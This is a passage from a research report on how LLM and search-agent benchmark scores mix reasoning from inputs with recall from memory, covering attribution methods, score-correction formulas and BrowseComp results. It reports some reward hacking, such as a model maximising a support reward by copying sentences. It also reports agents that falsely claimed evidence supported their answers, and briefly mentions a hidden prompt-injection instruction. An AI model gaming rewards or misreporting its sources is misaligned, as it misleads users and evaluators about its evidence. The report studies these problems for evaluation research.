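Value substitution requires a second answer to every question, so Abbas and colleagues also tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the claims their program had labelled as coming from memory. They measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to one from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

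| What the method measures | Mean AUROC across six models |
|---|---|
| Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| The largest drop in the claim's probability when one passage is removed | 0.61 |
| The change in the probability of the whole sentence without the passages | 0.67 |
| The change in the model's prediction at the disputed value without the passages | 0.79 |

The support check used an entailment classifier, whose results were indistinguishable from chance for all six models. The paper concludes that support checks are "structurally blind" to memory use, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer.

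That reasoning is correct for ordinary retrieval. If the passage and the model both give 1037, the passage supports the claim regardless of where the model got the number, so even a perfect support check would pass the claim.

But the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the altered passages no longer contained the original value. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed value, while 96.5% of its cited claims from the passages did. A program that searched the cited passage for the value would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on these claims, compared with 0.53 for the entailment classifier when it checked the same passages.

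The classifier gave claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than claims from the passages (0.21). It therefore failed to detect contradictions and often failed to detect support. Three other entailment classifiers also performed close to chance. Weak classifiers caused at least part of the failure on the altered passages.

Older entailment models often mishandled numbers. *UKP-Athene* (2018), a fact-checking system, did not reject a claim that the resting heart beats about 22 times a minute, although its evidence gave a rate of 72. *EQUATE* (2019) tested an early GPT model on pairs of news sentences in which one followed from the other. When the researchers changed a number to create a contradiction, the model's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%.

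A current judge model instructed to compare the numbers might do much better on the altered passages, but Abbas and colleagues did not test one. It still could not identify an answer's source when the passage and the answering model's memory agree.

### Removing parts of the input

Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting random sets of sentences. Each time, they measure *p*, the probability that the model would produce the same statement from what remains. They then fit a simple equation to the results:

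log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *b* is a constant. The weight *wᵢ* estimates how much that sentence contributed. Because most statements depend on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. This lets the method work with few deletions, and in one example 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

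*ContextCite* weights each input sentence by how much deleting it affects a statement, so no sentence should get a large weight if the statement came from memory. But when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B's claims, its AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance.

*ContextCite* does work well for other purposes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the input and the model followed it, the method ranked that instruction the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The model could not have known the instruction from training, and no other sentence in the input contained it.

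Suppose a model reads 1037, a well-known date, in a passage, but four other passages also contain the date and the model remembers it from training. Deleting the passage would have little effect on the answer, even if the model had used it. Deletion shows only whether the model needed the passage. To test whether the model follows the passage, one can change the date in it and see whether the answer changes.

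### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

The most successful methods compare the model's predictions at the exact point where it writes the disputed value. The researchers give the model the question and its answer up to that point, once with the passages and once without. They can then measure how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or part of a word) using entropy:

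*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. If the model already gives 1037 a high probability without the passages, adding them changes the entropy little, which suggests that the date came from memory. If the entropy is high without the passages and low with them, the passages probably supplied the date.

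This method's mean AUROC was 0.79. Applying a similar comparison to the whole sentence lowered it to 0.67, probably because most of the other words contain no information about where the date came from. In practice, nobody would know in advance which value to test. When Abbas and colleagues checked every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

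Even the detector with the better score can't flag individual claims reliably, because so few come from memory. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims from Qwen2.5-7B come from memory. Suppose also that the detector has an AUROC of 0.78 and its scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If it catches half of the claims from memory, it will correctly flag 41 claims and wrongly flag about 126, so only about a quarter of its flags will be right.

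Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *P* be the share of flags that are correct, and let *c* be the harm of missing a claim from memory divided by the harm of a false alarm. Flagging does more good than harm if *Pc* is greater than 1 − *P*, which means:

*P* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct. The best model's flags were correct 45% of the time, so flagging made matters worse.

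But a false alarm only makes a reader check a sound citation, while a missed claim misleads the reader about the evidence. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging breaks even when a quarter of the flags are correct. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by 7% or less for every other model.

### What a model knew and what it used

The detector's main weakness is that it measures whether the model knows a value, and a model can know a value without using that knowledge. Abbas and colleagues showed this by asking Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages. The table compares those answers with the results of value substitution.

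| | Followed the altered passages | Repeated the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the original value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not give it without passages | 199 | 6 |

The model could give the original value from memory for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The detector's AUROC was 0.65 on these 220 claims, where the answer could have come from either source, compared with 0.81 on claims the model did not know.

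The 191 claims (45% of the total) also show why a claim's source can be ambiguous. The model still gives the original value if a researcher removes the passages, which suggests that it used memory, but it changes its answer if she changes the passages, which suggests that it used them. In the original run, both sources agreed, and either could have been enough to produce the answer.

Agents also often disregard what they know. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the web search results that 14 models received and measured how often each model adopted a plausible false answer to a question it could answer correctly without searching. The average rate was 56.4%. For example, every model knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude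 Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%.

The frontier models did not necessarily answer from memory in the other 60% to 67% of cases. Search agents can search again, and an agent that rejects a false answer may give a third answer or none.

As in *Cited but Unused*, plausibility made a large difference. Across all questions, including those the models could not answer unaided, they adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers, 36.9% of invented names and implausible numbers, and 12.6% of answers taken from unrelated questions. Some models' displayed reasoning also shows that an agent can recall the correct value, question the tool's result and still report the false value without a warning. A final answer that matches the inputs therefore doesn't prove that the agent judged the inputs correct or recalled no other answer.

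Another difficulty is that altering a value creates a conflict that may change how the model works. Tighidet and colleagues' *MemoReason*, which compares real and fictitious documents, also tests documents with only some of the real details replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious details approached half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A mix of real and false details may be harder for a model than a document about something entirely unfamiliar.

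Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by giving the model only one possible source at a time. They first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to use the passage. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two cases apart using the model's internal activations.

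The best probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two kinds of case and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the activations contained much more information about the source than the wording did.

The probe may still have the same weakness as the entropy method. In its training examples, every name that came from memory was familiar to the model and every name that came from a passage was unfamiliar, so the probe could have learned to detect familiar names. Some evidence against this is that the probe also worked, and outperformed an earlier probe, on prompts that contradicted facts the model had learned.

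The probe's training examples do not include cases where the passage and memory agree, although these are common in ordinary retrieval. To check the probe's output in those cases, a researcher would need another test of whether the model used the passage, such as value substitution, which would bring back the conflict that Brink and colleagues wanted to avoid. The method also requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

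## How do these claims change a benchmark score?

A benchmark usually gives an agent a single score. If some of the right answers come from memory, an agent that knows a lot can score higher than one that reads its inputs better. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be and why it is hard to subtract from the score afterwards.

### What the score should measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. In this report, that ability is drawing conclusions from inputs. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed, 81% scored at least some answers by exact match, which doesn't show whether a model inferred an answer from its input or recalled it from memory. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

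Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark is not meant to measure world knowledge, its designers test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. They are mainly concerned about models that fail because they lack knowledge. True but unsupported answers cause the opposite problem, because models succeed by using knowledge that the benchmark was not meant to reward.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a valid agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task. In τ-bench, one of the benchmarks the paper examines, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed all of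 these, because the grader checked only that the booking records had not changed. That agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o.

The question of whether lung cancer is more common among the smokers in the patient table lacks task validity, because an agent can correctly answer "yes" without opening the table. Better grading would not help, since the answer is right. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the missing condition, which is that the intended ability has to be necessary for success.

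### How memory inflates an answer score

Let *D* be the share of tasks whose answers an agent can derive from the inputs, and *M* the share it can answer from memory. Suppose the agent succeeds whenever either source gives it the answer. Suppose also that the two are independent, so it is no more likely to remember an answer it can derive than one it can't. Its answer score *A* is then:

*A* = *D* + (1 − *D*)*M*

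The second term is the inflation. It covers the tasks that the agent could not derive but remembered anyway.

| | Can derive (*D*) | Can remember (*M*) | Added by memory | Answer score (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Agent Y | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Agent Y ranks first, although it can derive a third fewer answers than X. Memory accounts for 40% of Y's correct answers and only 6% of X's. With these values of *D*, Y overtakes X once Y remembers more than 40% of the answers. That figure is realistic for search benchmarks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models without tools answered an average of 38.9% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

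Memory also narrows the score gap between agents that remember the same amount. If two agents both have *M* = 0.45 and their values of *D* differ by 0.20, their scores differ by only 0.11. The better reasoner still ranks first, but a small benchmark might not detect the difference.

### Can the inflation be subtracted?

Rearranging the formula gives *D*:

*D* = (*A* − *M*) / (1 − *M*)

An evaluator could estimate *M* with a no-input baseline, which is the agent's score without the documents, data or tools. The corrected score is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60 for X and 0.22 / 0.55 = 0.40 for Y, which restores the right order.

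Teachers use the same formula to measure how much a class has learned, with the score before the course as *M* and the score after it as *A*. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of physics teaching, warns that the result can become a large negative number for a student who starts with a high score and then does slightly worse. Similarly, if an agent scored 0.95 without inputs and 0.93 with them, the formula would give a meaningless value of −0.40 for its ability to derive answers.

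Smaller errors in *M* also matter. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, tested ten models on regulatory questions without giving them evidence, once with a prompt that let them decline and once with a prompt that required an answer. Most scores barely changed, but requiring an answer raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.7 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 12.5. If Y's baseline were wrong by up to 12 points in either direction, the estimate of *D* could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.51.

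The independence assumption is another weakness. To correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, test designers similarly assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports that this assumption predicted a drop of 0.79 points when the number of options rose from five to ten. The actual drop was much larger, and the prediction can fail when a model has partial knowledge.

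Deriving and remembering are probably not independent either. Tighidet and colleagues found that models reason more accurately about familiar documents, even though they rarely give remembered answers about fictitious ones. An agent may therefore be best at deriving the answers it already remembers, in which case many of its remembered answers add nothing to its score and the formula subtracts too much.

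Without the independence assumption, an evaluator can only put limits on *D*. If the agent can derive every answer that it remembers, memory adds nothing and *D* equals *A*. If it can't derive any of them, memory adds the full *M* and *D* equals *A* − *M*. So:

*A* − *M* ≤ *D* ≤ *A*

*D* is between 0.54 and 0.64 for X and between 0.22 and 0.67 for Y. Since the first range lies entirely inside the second, the two scores and two baselines can't show which agent is better at deriving answers.

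The lower limit can still be informative. The model Kimi-K3 answered all 98 of Hu and colleagues' questions when it had evidence that contained the answers, and 36 when it didn't. The correction gives *D* = 1, as it does for any perfect score. The limits show only that the model could derive between 62 and 98 of the answers from the evidence, but 62 is enough to rule out memory as the main explanation for its score.

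### What the no-input baseline misses

Even these limits assume that memory contributes no more when the inputs are present than when they are absent, but the inputs can raise or lower memory's contribution.

Documents in the prompt can make a model use less of what it learned in training, as an unrelated passage did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. When this happens, a baseline measured without the documents overstates how much the model's memory adds to its benchmark score.

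The inputs can also prompt recall. Suppose a question asks whether the lung cancer rate in the patient table is above the national rate, which is in a second document. An agent with no inputs can't answer, so the question adds nothing to *M*. An agent with the inputs might calculate the rate from the table but recall the national rate without opening the second document. *Hi-Q* (2026), which studies how models refine search queries, found that GPT-5 often supplied intermediate facts it had never retrieved. In such cases, *D* could even be below *A* − *M*.

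Another approach is to check whether the correct answer ever appeared in what the agent retrieved. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) did this for PoG, an agent that looks up facts in a database of linked entities. PoG answered 39.33% of questions correctly, but the correct answer appeared in its results for only 35.70%. Even if PoG got all of those right, the other 3.63 percentage points of its score, or 9.2% of its correct answers, came from somewhere other than its results. The true share could be higher, because PoG may also have answered from memory when the correct answer was in its results.

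### A confound in a real experiment

In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), Cai, Zhao and Li studied which parts of a search system need a large model. In their system, a main agent breaks a question into smaller ones, sub-agents search for the answers, and a separate model writes the final answer from their reports. They wanted to vary the main agent and the sub-agents while keeping the answering model fixed.

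The researchers considered a DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B as the answering model, and chose Qwen3-32B. They had given both models the 3,869 test questions with no retrieved evidence. DeepSeek's answers matched the reference exactly 36.65% of the time, and Qwen3-32B's 18.58%. The complete system scored 36.55% with Qwen3-14B as both the main agent and the sub-agents. DeepSeek could therefore have matched that result without any search, so a good score with DeepSeek would have been weak evidence that the system searched well.

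The main agent answered 256 of the original 4,125 questions without searching, so these had also been removed. Of those removed, 182 came from PopQA, a set of 1,000 questions about individual people, places and works.

Qwen3-32B gets almost a fifth of the questions right without evidence, so Cai and colleagues go too far in concluding that its correct answers depend on the evidence and not on memory. But because the same model wrote the answers in every test, its memory is unlikely to explain the differences between systems.

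The main agent's memory is harder to rule out. When the smallest Qwen model was both main agent and sub-agent, the score was 27.86%. Replacing only the main agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised it to 39.18%. Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to better decomposition of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may also have put some intermediate facts from memory into its search requests, which the answering model could read. The instructions prohibited this, but the paper does not report how often it happened.

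### When the evidence lacks the answer

Some benchmarks assume that the inputs contain the answer when they don't. Hu and colleagues examined this problem in MexRegQA, a set of questions mostly about Mexican financial regulation. The benchmark originally treated a question as covered if a search returned text sufficiently similar to it. Of the 135 questions that met this test, 98 had all the evidence needed for the reference answer, 13 had part of it, 22 had none, and two were defective.

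The 22 questions without evidence distorted the scores in both directions. On 13 of them, both models tested at that stage reported what the supplied text contained and lost marks for omitting facts that were not in it. On the other nine, at least one model gave the right answer from memory, and the benchmark counted this as successful use of evidence. In most of those nine cases, the model said that the fact came from outside the supplied text, but this did not raise its answer score.

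Both models had scored 85.9% on the covered questions and 100% on the 98 with full evidence. Across 11 models, removing the questions with inadequate evidence changed whether the difference was statistically significant for 14 of the 55 possible pairs.

Hu and colleagues also used AI systems to classify nine models' responses to the 35 questions with partial or missing evidence. Of these responses, 38% included a false statement that the text supported the answer, 29% were correct answers from memory, 25% were wrong answers from memory, and 9% were refusals to answer. The exact shares are uncertain because AI systems also judged the evidence, and no regulatory expert checked those judgements or the classifications.

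### When a support score hides falsehoods

A benchmark could avoid rewarding memory by scoring only the share of claims that the inputs support. But this score treats harmless and dangerous additions alike. Suppose two agents each write a report of 20 claims about the patient table, and 16 claims in each report are both true and supported by the table.

| | Supported and true | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false | Support score | Factual precision |
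|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Second report | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Factual precision is the share of claims that are true. Both reports get the same support score, although the second contains four times as many false claims. A doctor who relied on the second report might tell four patients something untrue about quitting smoking.

Factual precision alone has the opposite fault, because it doesn't show that three of the first report's true claims are unsupported. Readers need both numbers or, better still, the counts in the middle columns.

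### When a benchmark alters the inputs

Some benchmarks change the inputs to support a different conclusion from the one a model remembers. With the swapped smoker column, for example, an agent that still reports more cancer among smokers gets no marks.

That is the right result for a test of faithfulness, but memory now lowers the score instead of raising it. In the extreme case, an agent always answers from memory when it can, so it succeeds only if it can derive the new answer and doesn't remember the old one. If deriving and remembering are independent, its score is *D*(1 − *M*), which is 0.54 for X and 0.22 for Y. Y was three points ahead on the original inputs but could be as much as 32 points behind on the altered ones, with no change in either agent's ability.

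Other benchmarks use altered inputs to test whether a model can resist false information. *RAG-Stress* (2026) defines the "misleading rate" as the share of questions a model can answer correctly without documents for which it gives the false answer from edited evidence. A model that follows its inputs faithfully does badly on this measure. The same answer can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another, so a score on altered inputs means little unless the designers say which behaviour they want.

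Scores on tests of resistance also depend on what each model knows, since a model can't restore a fact it never learned. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured this knowledge without giving the models any documents. The models knew 73.0% to 92.8% of the answers in one benchmark of factual conflicts, CounterFact, but only 39.4% to 61.2% in another, ConflictBank.

In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B often reported the altered value and questioned it. Neither kind of scoring handles such an answer well. *RAG-Stress* would not count the model as misled if the answer also gave the true value, but a benchmark that accepts only the altered value might mark the answer wrong.

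### Comparisons over time and on new material

Newer models often know more, so their scores on an old benchmark can rise even if they are no better at using evidence. *Hi-Q* reports that, without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini has an exact-match score of 13.1% and GPT-5 has 25.0% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. If both models could derive 40% of the answers, and the formula for *A* held, their scores with retrieval would be 47.9% and 55.0%. A reader might mistake the seven-point difference for progress in research skills.

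Old tests make this distortion worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers evaluate most search agents on the same six question sets, including MuSiQue. The documents behind these questions are public and older than the models, so every score partly reflects what the models remember from training.

Averaging scores across several benchmarks does not necessarily remove the error that memory introduces, because larger models tend to remember more, which can raise their scores on every benchmark at once. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for inferring abilities from many benchmark scores often end up measuring model size.

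The inflation disappears when the material is new. An agent can't remember unpublished patient records it has never seen, so *M* is close to zero and the score falls to *D*. Agent X would drop from 0.64 to 0.60, and Agent Y from 0.67 to 0.40. A hospital that chose Y for its benchmark score would have picked the worse agent. The drop might be even larger, because unfamiliar material can also make derivation harder, as it did in *MemoReason*.

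Whether this makes the original score invalid depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants correct answers to questions about public knowledge may reasonably prefer Y. But it is a mistake to use the same score to predict how well an agent will analyse unpublished evidence.

### Training on answer scores

Developers also use answer scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. Raising Y's *M* by one percentage point adds 0.60 points to its score under the formula for *A*, while raising its *D* by the same amount adds 0.55. Training can teach the model to rely more on the facts it already has, even if it doesn't teach it many new ones.

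Chen, Zhang and Cai (*MedAgent-R1*, 2026) found signs of this in a medical search agent with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on examples of well-supported reasoning and then rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or whose citation did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

That measure doesn't separate true claims from false ones. It also counts claims supported by a document the agent didn't cite, so some of the increase could reflect careless citation. A second experiment suggests more directly that the agent answers from memory. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, the agent's accuracy fell by only 5 points. It fell by 17 points for a version that received credit for a correct answer only if its citations supported its claims. With the real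 evidence, that version was just as accurate as the first, at 75.1%, and only 4.7% of its claims were uncited or unsupported.

A judge model rated each agent from 0 to 5 on five qualities. After training on answers alone, the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but the overall quality score, which averages the five ratings, rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because the ratings for correctness, relevance and consistency increased.

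Agents with almost equal answer scores can also differ greatly in how they treat evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) compared two versions of Search-R1, an agent trained on answer correctness. On one set of questions, the two versions scored 48.0% and 48.8% on exact match. A judge model rated the first version's reasoning as making proper use of the retrieved text in 68.5% of cases, compared with 24.1% for the second. The second version's written reasoning rarely contained its final answer, so it may have used some evidence without writing this down.

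Rewarding a model only for making supported statements causes a different failure. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a model trained this way reached 98.9% of the maximum reward by copying sentences from its sources and writing statements with little content. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its exact-match score fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. An agent with the patient table could earn the full reward by copying a single row.

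## How much do search agents' scores owe to what the model already knew?

A search agent answers questions by looking for information online and reading what it finds. Developers often compare such agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. If a model can answer some of these questions without searching, its score partly measures memory. To estimate how much of the score comes from memory, researchers have taken away the search tools, removed the documents that support the answers, and asked about events too recent for the model to know.

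### BrowseComp and its fixed document collection

BrowseComp questions are hard to answer but easy to check, because their writers started from an answer and worked backwards. In one example, the answer is the title of a research publication about bread-making. The only clues are that it appeared before June 2023, mentions cultural traditions, science and cooking, and has three authors, including an assistant professor in West Bengal and someone with a PhD. An enormous number of publications could fit those clues, but anyone given the title can check it by looking up who wrote it.

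*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's creators confirmed that existing models, including ChatGPT with and without browsing, could not solve the questions. Memory would therefore have added almost nothing to those models' scores.

Agents normally answer BrowseComp questions on the live web, where pages change and search engines keep their ranking methods secret. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which they built in three steps:

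1. They gave OpenAI's model o3 each question together with its answer, and asked it for web pages that supported every clue.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and searching for missing ones. The researchers kept a question only if its pages were enough to answer it, which left 830 questions.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers added pages that Google returned for them. These "hard negatives" look relevant but don't support the answer.

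The average question has about six supporting documents, three of which contain the answer, and 76 hard negatives. Given all the supporting documents for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, so the documents are nearly always sufficient.

Chen and colleagues also tested ten models without documents. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 19.5%, while the other eight scored below 8%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 and o3 had trained on BrowseComp questions, but they could also have learned the facts from ordinary web pages.

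Memory could explain GPT-5's entire lead over o3. With the best search program, GPT-5 scored 70.1% and o3 scored 63.5%, a lead of 6.6 points. Without documents, GPT-5 led by 6.7 points. Searching added about 44 points to each model's score with the best program and just under 30 with a weaker one. GPT-5 may still be the better searcher, because it might also have found some of its remembered answers by searching. The correction formula from the previous section, which assumes some such overlap, puts it about five points ahead.

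GPT-5 can answer some BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents, so memory can affect an agent's score. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests how search agents handle contradictory documents, still chose the benchmark partly on the assumption that its documents were too recent for current models to know.

### Taking away the tools

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, examined newer models. In its first test, six models answered BrowseComp questions without tools, with four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

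That measure is more generous than an ordinary score, because one correct attempt in four counts as a full success. MiniMax's average accuracy on a single attempt could be from 11.1%, if it was right only once on each question it solved, to 44.5%, if it was right all four times. The 44.5% is therefore not comparable with a published BrowseComp score, which is usually an average.

With tools, and again counting the best of four attempts, MiniMax scored 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%. Although MiniMax ranked higher, it gained much less from search, rising 28.5 points from 44.5% while DeepSeek rose 49.4 points from 20.4%. The starting scores are not fully comparable, because the researchers turned off DeepSeek's reasoning for the test without tools and left MiniMax's at its default. DeepSeek might have answered more questions from memory with reasoning on.

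### Taking away the evidence

In the second test, the agents could search BrowseComp-Plus, but the researchers had removed every supporting document from the index, leaving only irrelevant documents and hard negatives. Across six models, the agents answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no tools. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% to 8.0%. Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest score, 2.3%, down from 25.5% without tools.

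*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mainly use search to confirm what they already believe, and that they don't fall back on a correct belief when search doesn't confirm it. The result supports part of this, but memory alone didn't determine the agents' answers. An agent that answered purely from memory would have kept its score of about 26% whatever the index contained, whereas removing the documents changed most of the answers.

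At least two other things could explain part of the drop. One is that the hard negatives led the agents to wrong answers. These documents match parts of the question, so they can suggest a plausible but incorrect person or title. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues altered search results, models often gave up answers they had known without searching.

The other explanation is that the agents had different instructions. Without tools, the prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that had a correct guess but found no support for it might therefore have withheld it. The two Kimi models used a different search prompt and still fell below 3%, so the default prompt's wording is probably not the whole explanation.

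The two explanations have opposite implications for faithfulness. An agent that withholds an unsupported answer is behaving faithfully, while one that adopts a wrong answer from a misleading page is judging evidence poorly. *LiveBrowseComp* counts both as failures and does not report how often each occurred. Repeating the test with the same prompt in both conditions, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

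In the remaining 6.2%, the agents answered correctly although the index contained no document labelled as supporting their answers, so most of these answers were probably unfaithful but factual hallucinations. A few may have had support, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection could contain unlabelled relevant documents.

### Tracing the searches

The third test traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. If it appeared in the model's own reasoning before it appeared in any search result, the researchers classed the query as originating from the model. More than half of each model's queries originated from the model, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

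This is weaker evidence of memory than it may seem. An agent can infer a new name or date by combining facts from several pages, and that name or date will first appear in its own reasoning. BrowseComp questions also almost force an agent to guess. Searching for "assistant professor in West Bengal" is unlikely to find the publication on bread, so a sensible agent proposes some possible subjects and searches for each.

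In the same test, agents often neglected good evidence. After an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, information from it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had measured something similar, and their agents eventually cited between 55% and 79% of the supporting documents they retrieved. The two results are hard to compare because the models differed, the three-round limit misses evidence that an agent uses later, and an agent can cite a document without using it.

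### Is checking a good guess a fault?

Suppose an agent guesses the title of the bread publication, finds the page and confirms each clue. The page supports its answer, but the guess came from memory. This differs from post-rationalisation as long as the agent would have changed its answer if the page had contradicted it.

This is a useful skill for someone who wants the title. Scientists also start from hunches, and a researcher who expects more lung cancer among smokers can reasonably check that against a table of patient data. But an agent goes wrong when it looks only for support for its hunch, or stops at the first page that fits some of the clues.

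BrowseComp gives an agent full marks for a correct guess, whether the agent verified all of the clues or none. Every BrowseComp question has an answer that someone can confirm. But the patient table has no column for years of smoking, so an agent can't use it to confirm even a good guess about the effect of long-term smoking. An agent used to its guesses turning out to be right may report the guess anyway.

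Good guesses also make a score a less reliable guide to how an agent would do on new problems. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents finished a large group of BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. On unfamiliar material, they would have to find an answer before they could check it.

### Questions about the past 90 days

To test this, the researchers wrote 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and removed any that had attracted wide attention.

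One question describes a film by two production companies, one of which is named after a 1970s budgeting method that starts every budget from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped any question that someone solved within 30 minutes. Other checkers looked for older pages containing the same information. The researchers also dropped a question if these checkers could replace all its recent pages with older ones.

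Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2%. The table shows their average scores with tools on both benchmarks.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
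| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Some models changed rank on the new questions. GLM 5.1 scored 3.7 points lower than DeepSeek v3.2 there, after scoring 16.6 points higher on BrowseComp.

The researchers also report that scores on BrowseComp have a correlation of 0.53 with scores on LiveBrowseComp and 0.79 with scores on BrowseComp-ZH, its Chinese-language counterpart. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the two benchmarks rise together in a straight line. They conclude that a high score on an old benchmark is a poor guide to performance on fresh questions.

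That conclusion depends heavily on one model. The correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp scores, recalculated from the table, is 0.58. Without DeepSeek v3.2, it rises to 0.81, while BrowseComp's correlation with the Chinese benchmark falls to about 0.74. Among the other ten models, then, BrowseComp predicted the new scores at least as well as the Chinese ones. The drop in scores is much better established than the change in rankings.

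The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time on both. This makes it less likely that the agents' scores fell simply because the questions were harder.

Even so, the questions that models can answer without tools don't account for the whole drop. Kimi-K2.5 could answer only 19.7% of the older questions without tools, even with four attempts, but its score fell by 30.1 points. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many without tools, but its score fell by only slightly more.

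Memory may help in ways that a test without tools can't detect, such as suggesting where to look or supplying one fact in a longer chain. This could happen on the new benchmark too. One question asks for the year of a vulnerability in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify that vulnerability, the agent has to find the severity score of another one disclosed in 2026, but it could then recall the year from memory.

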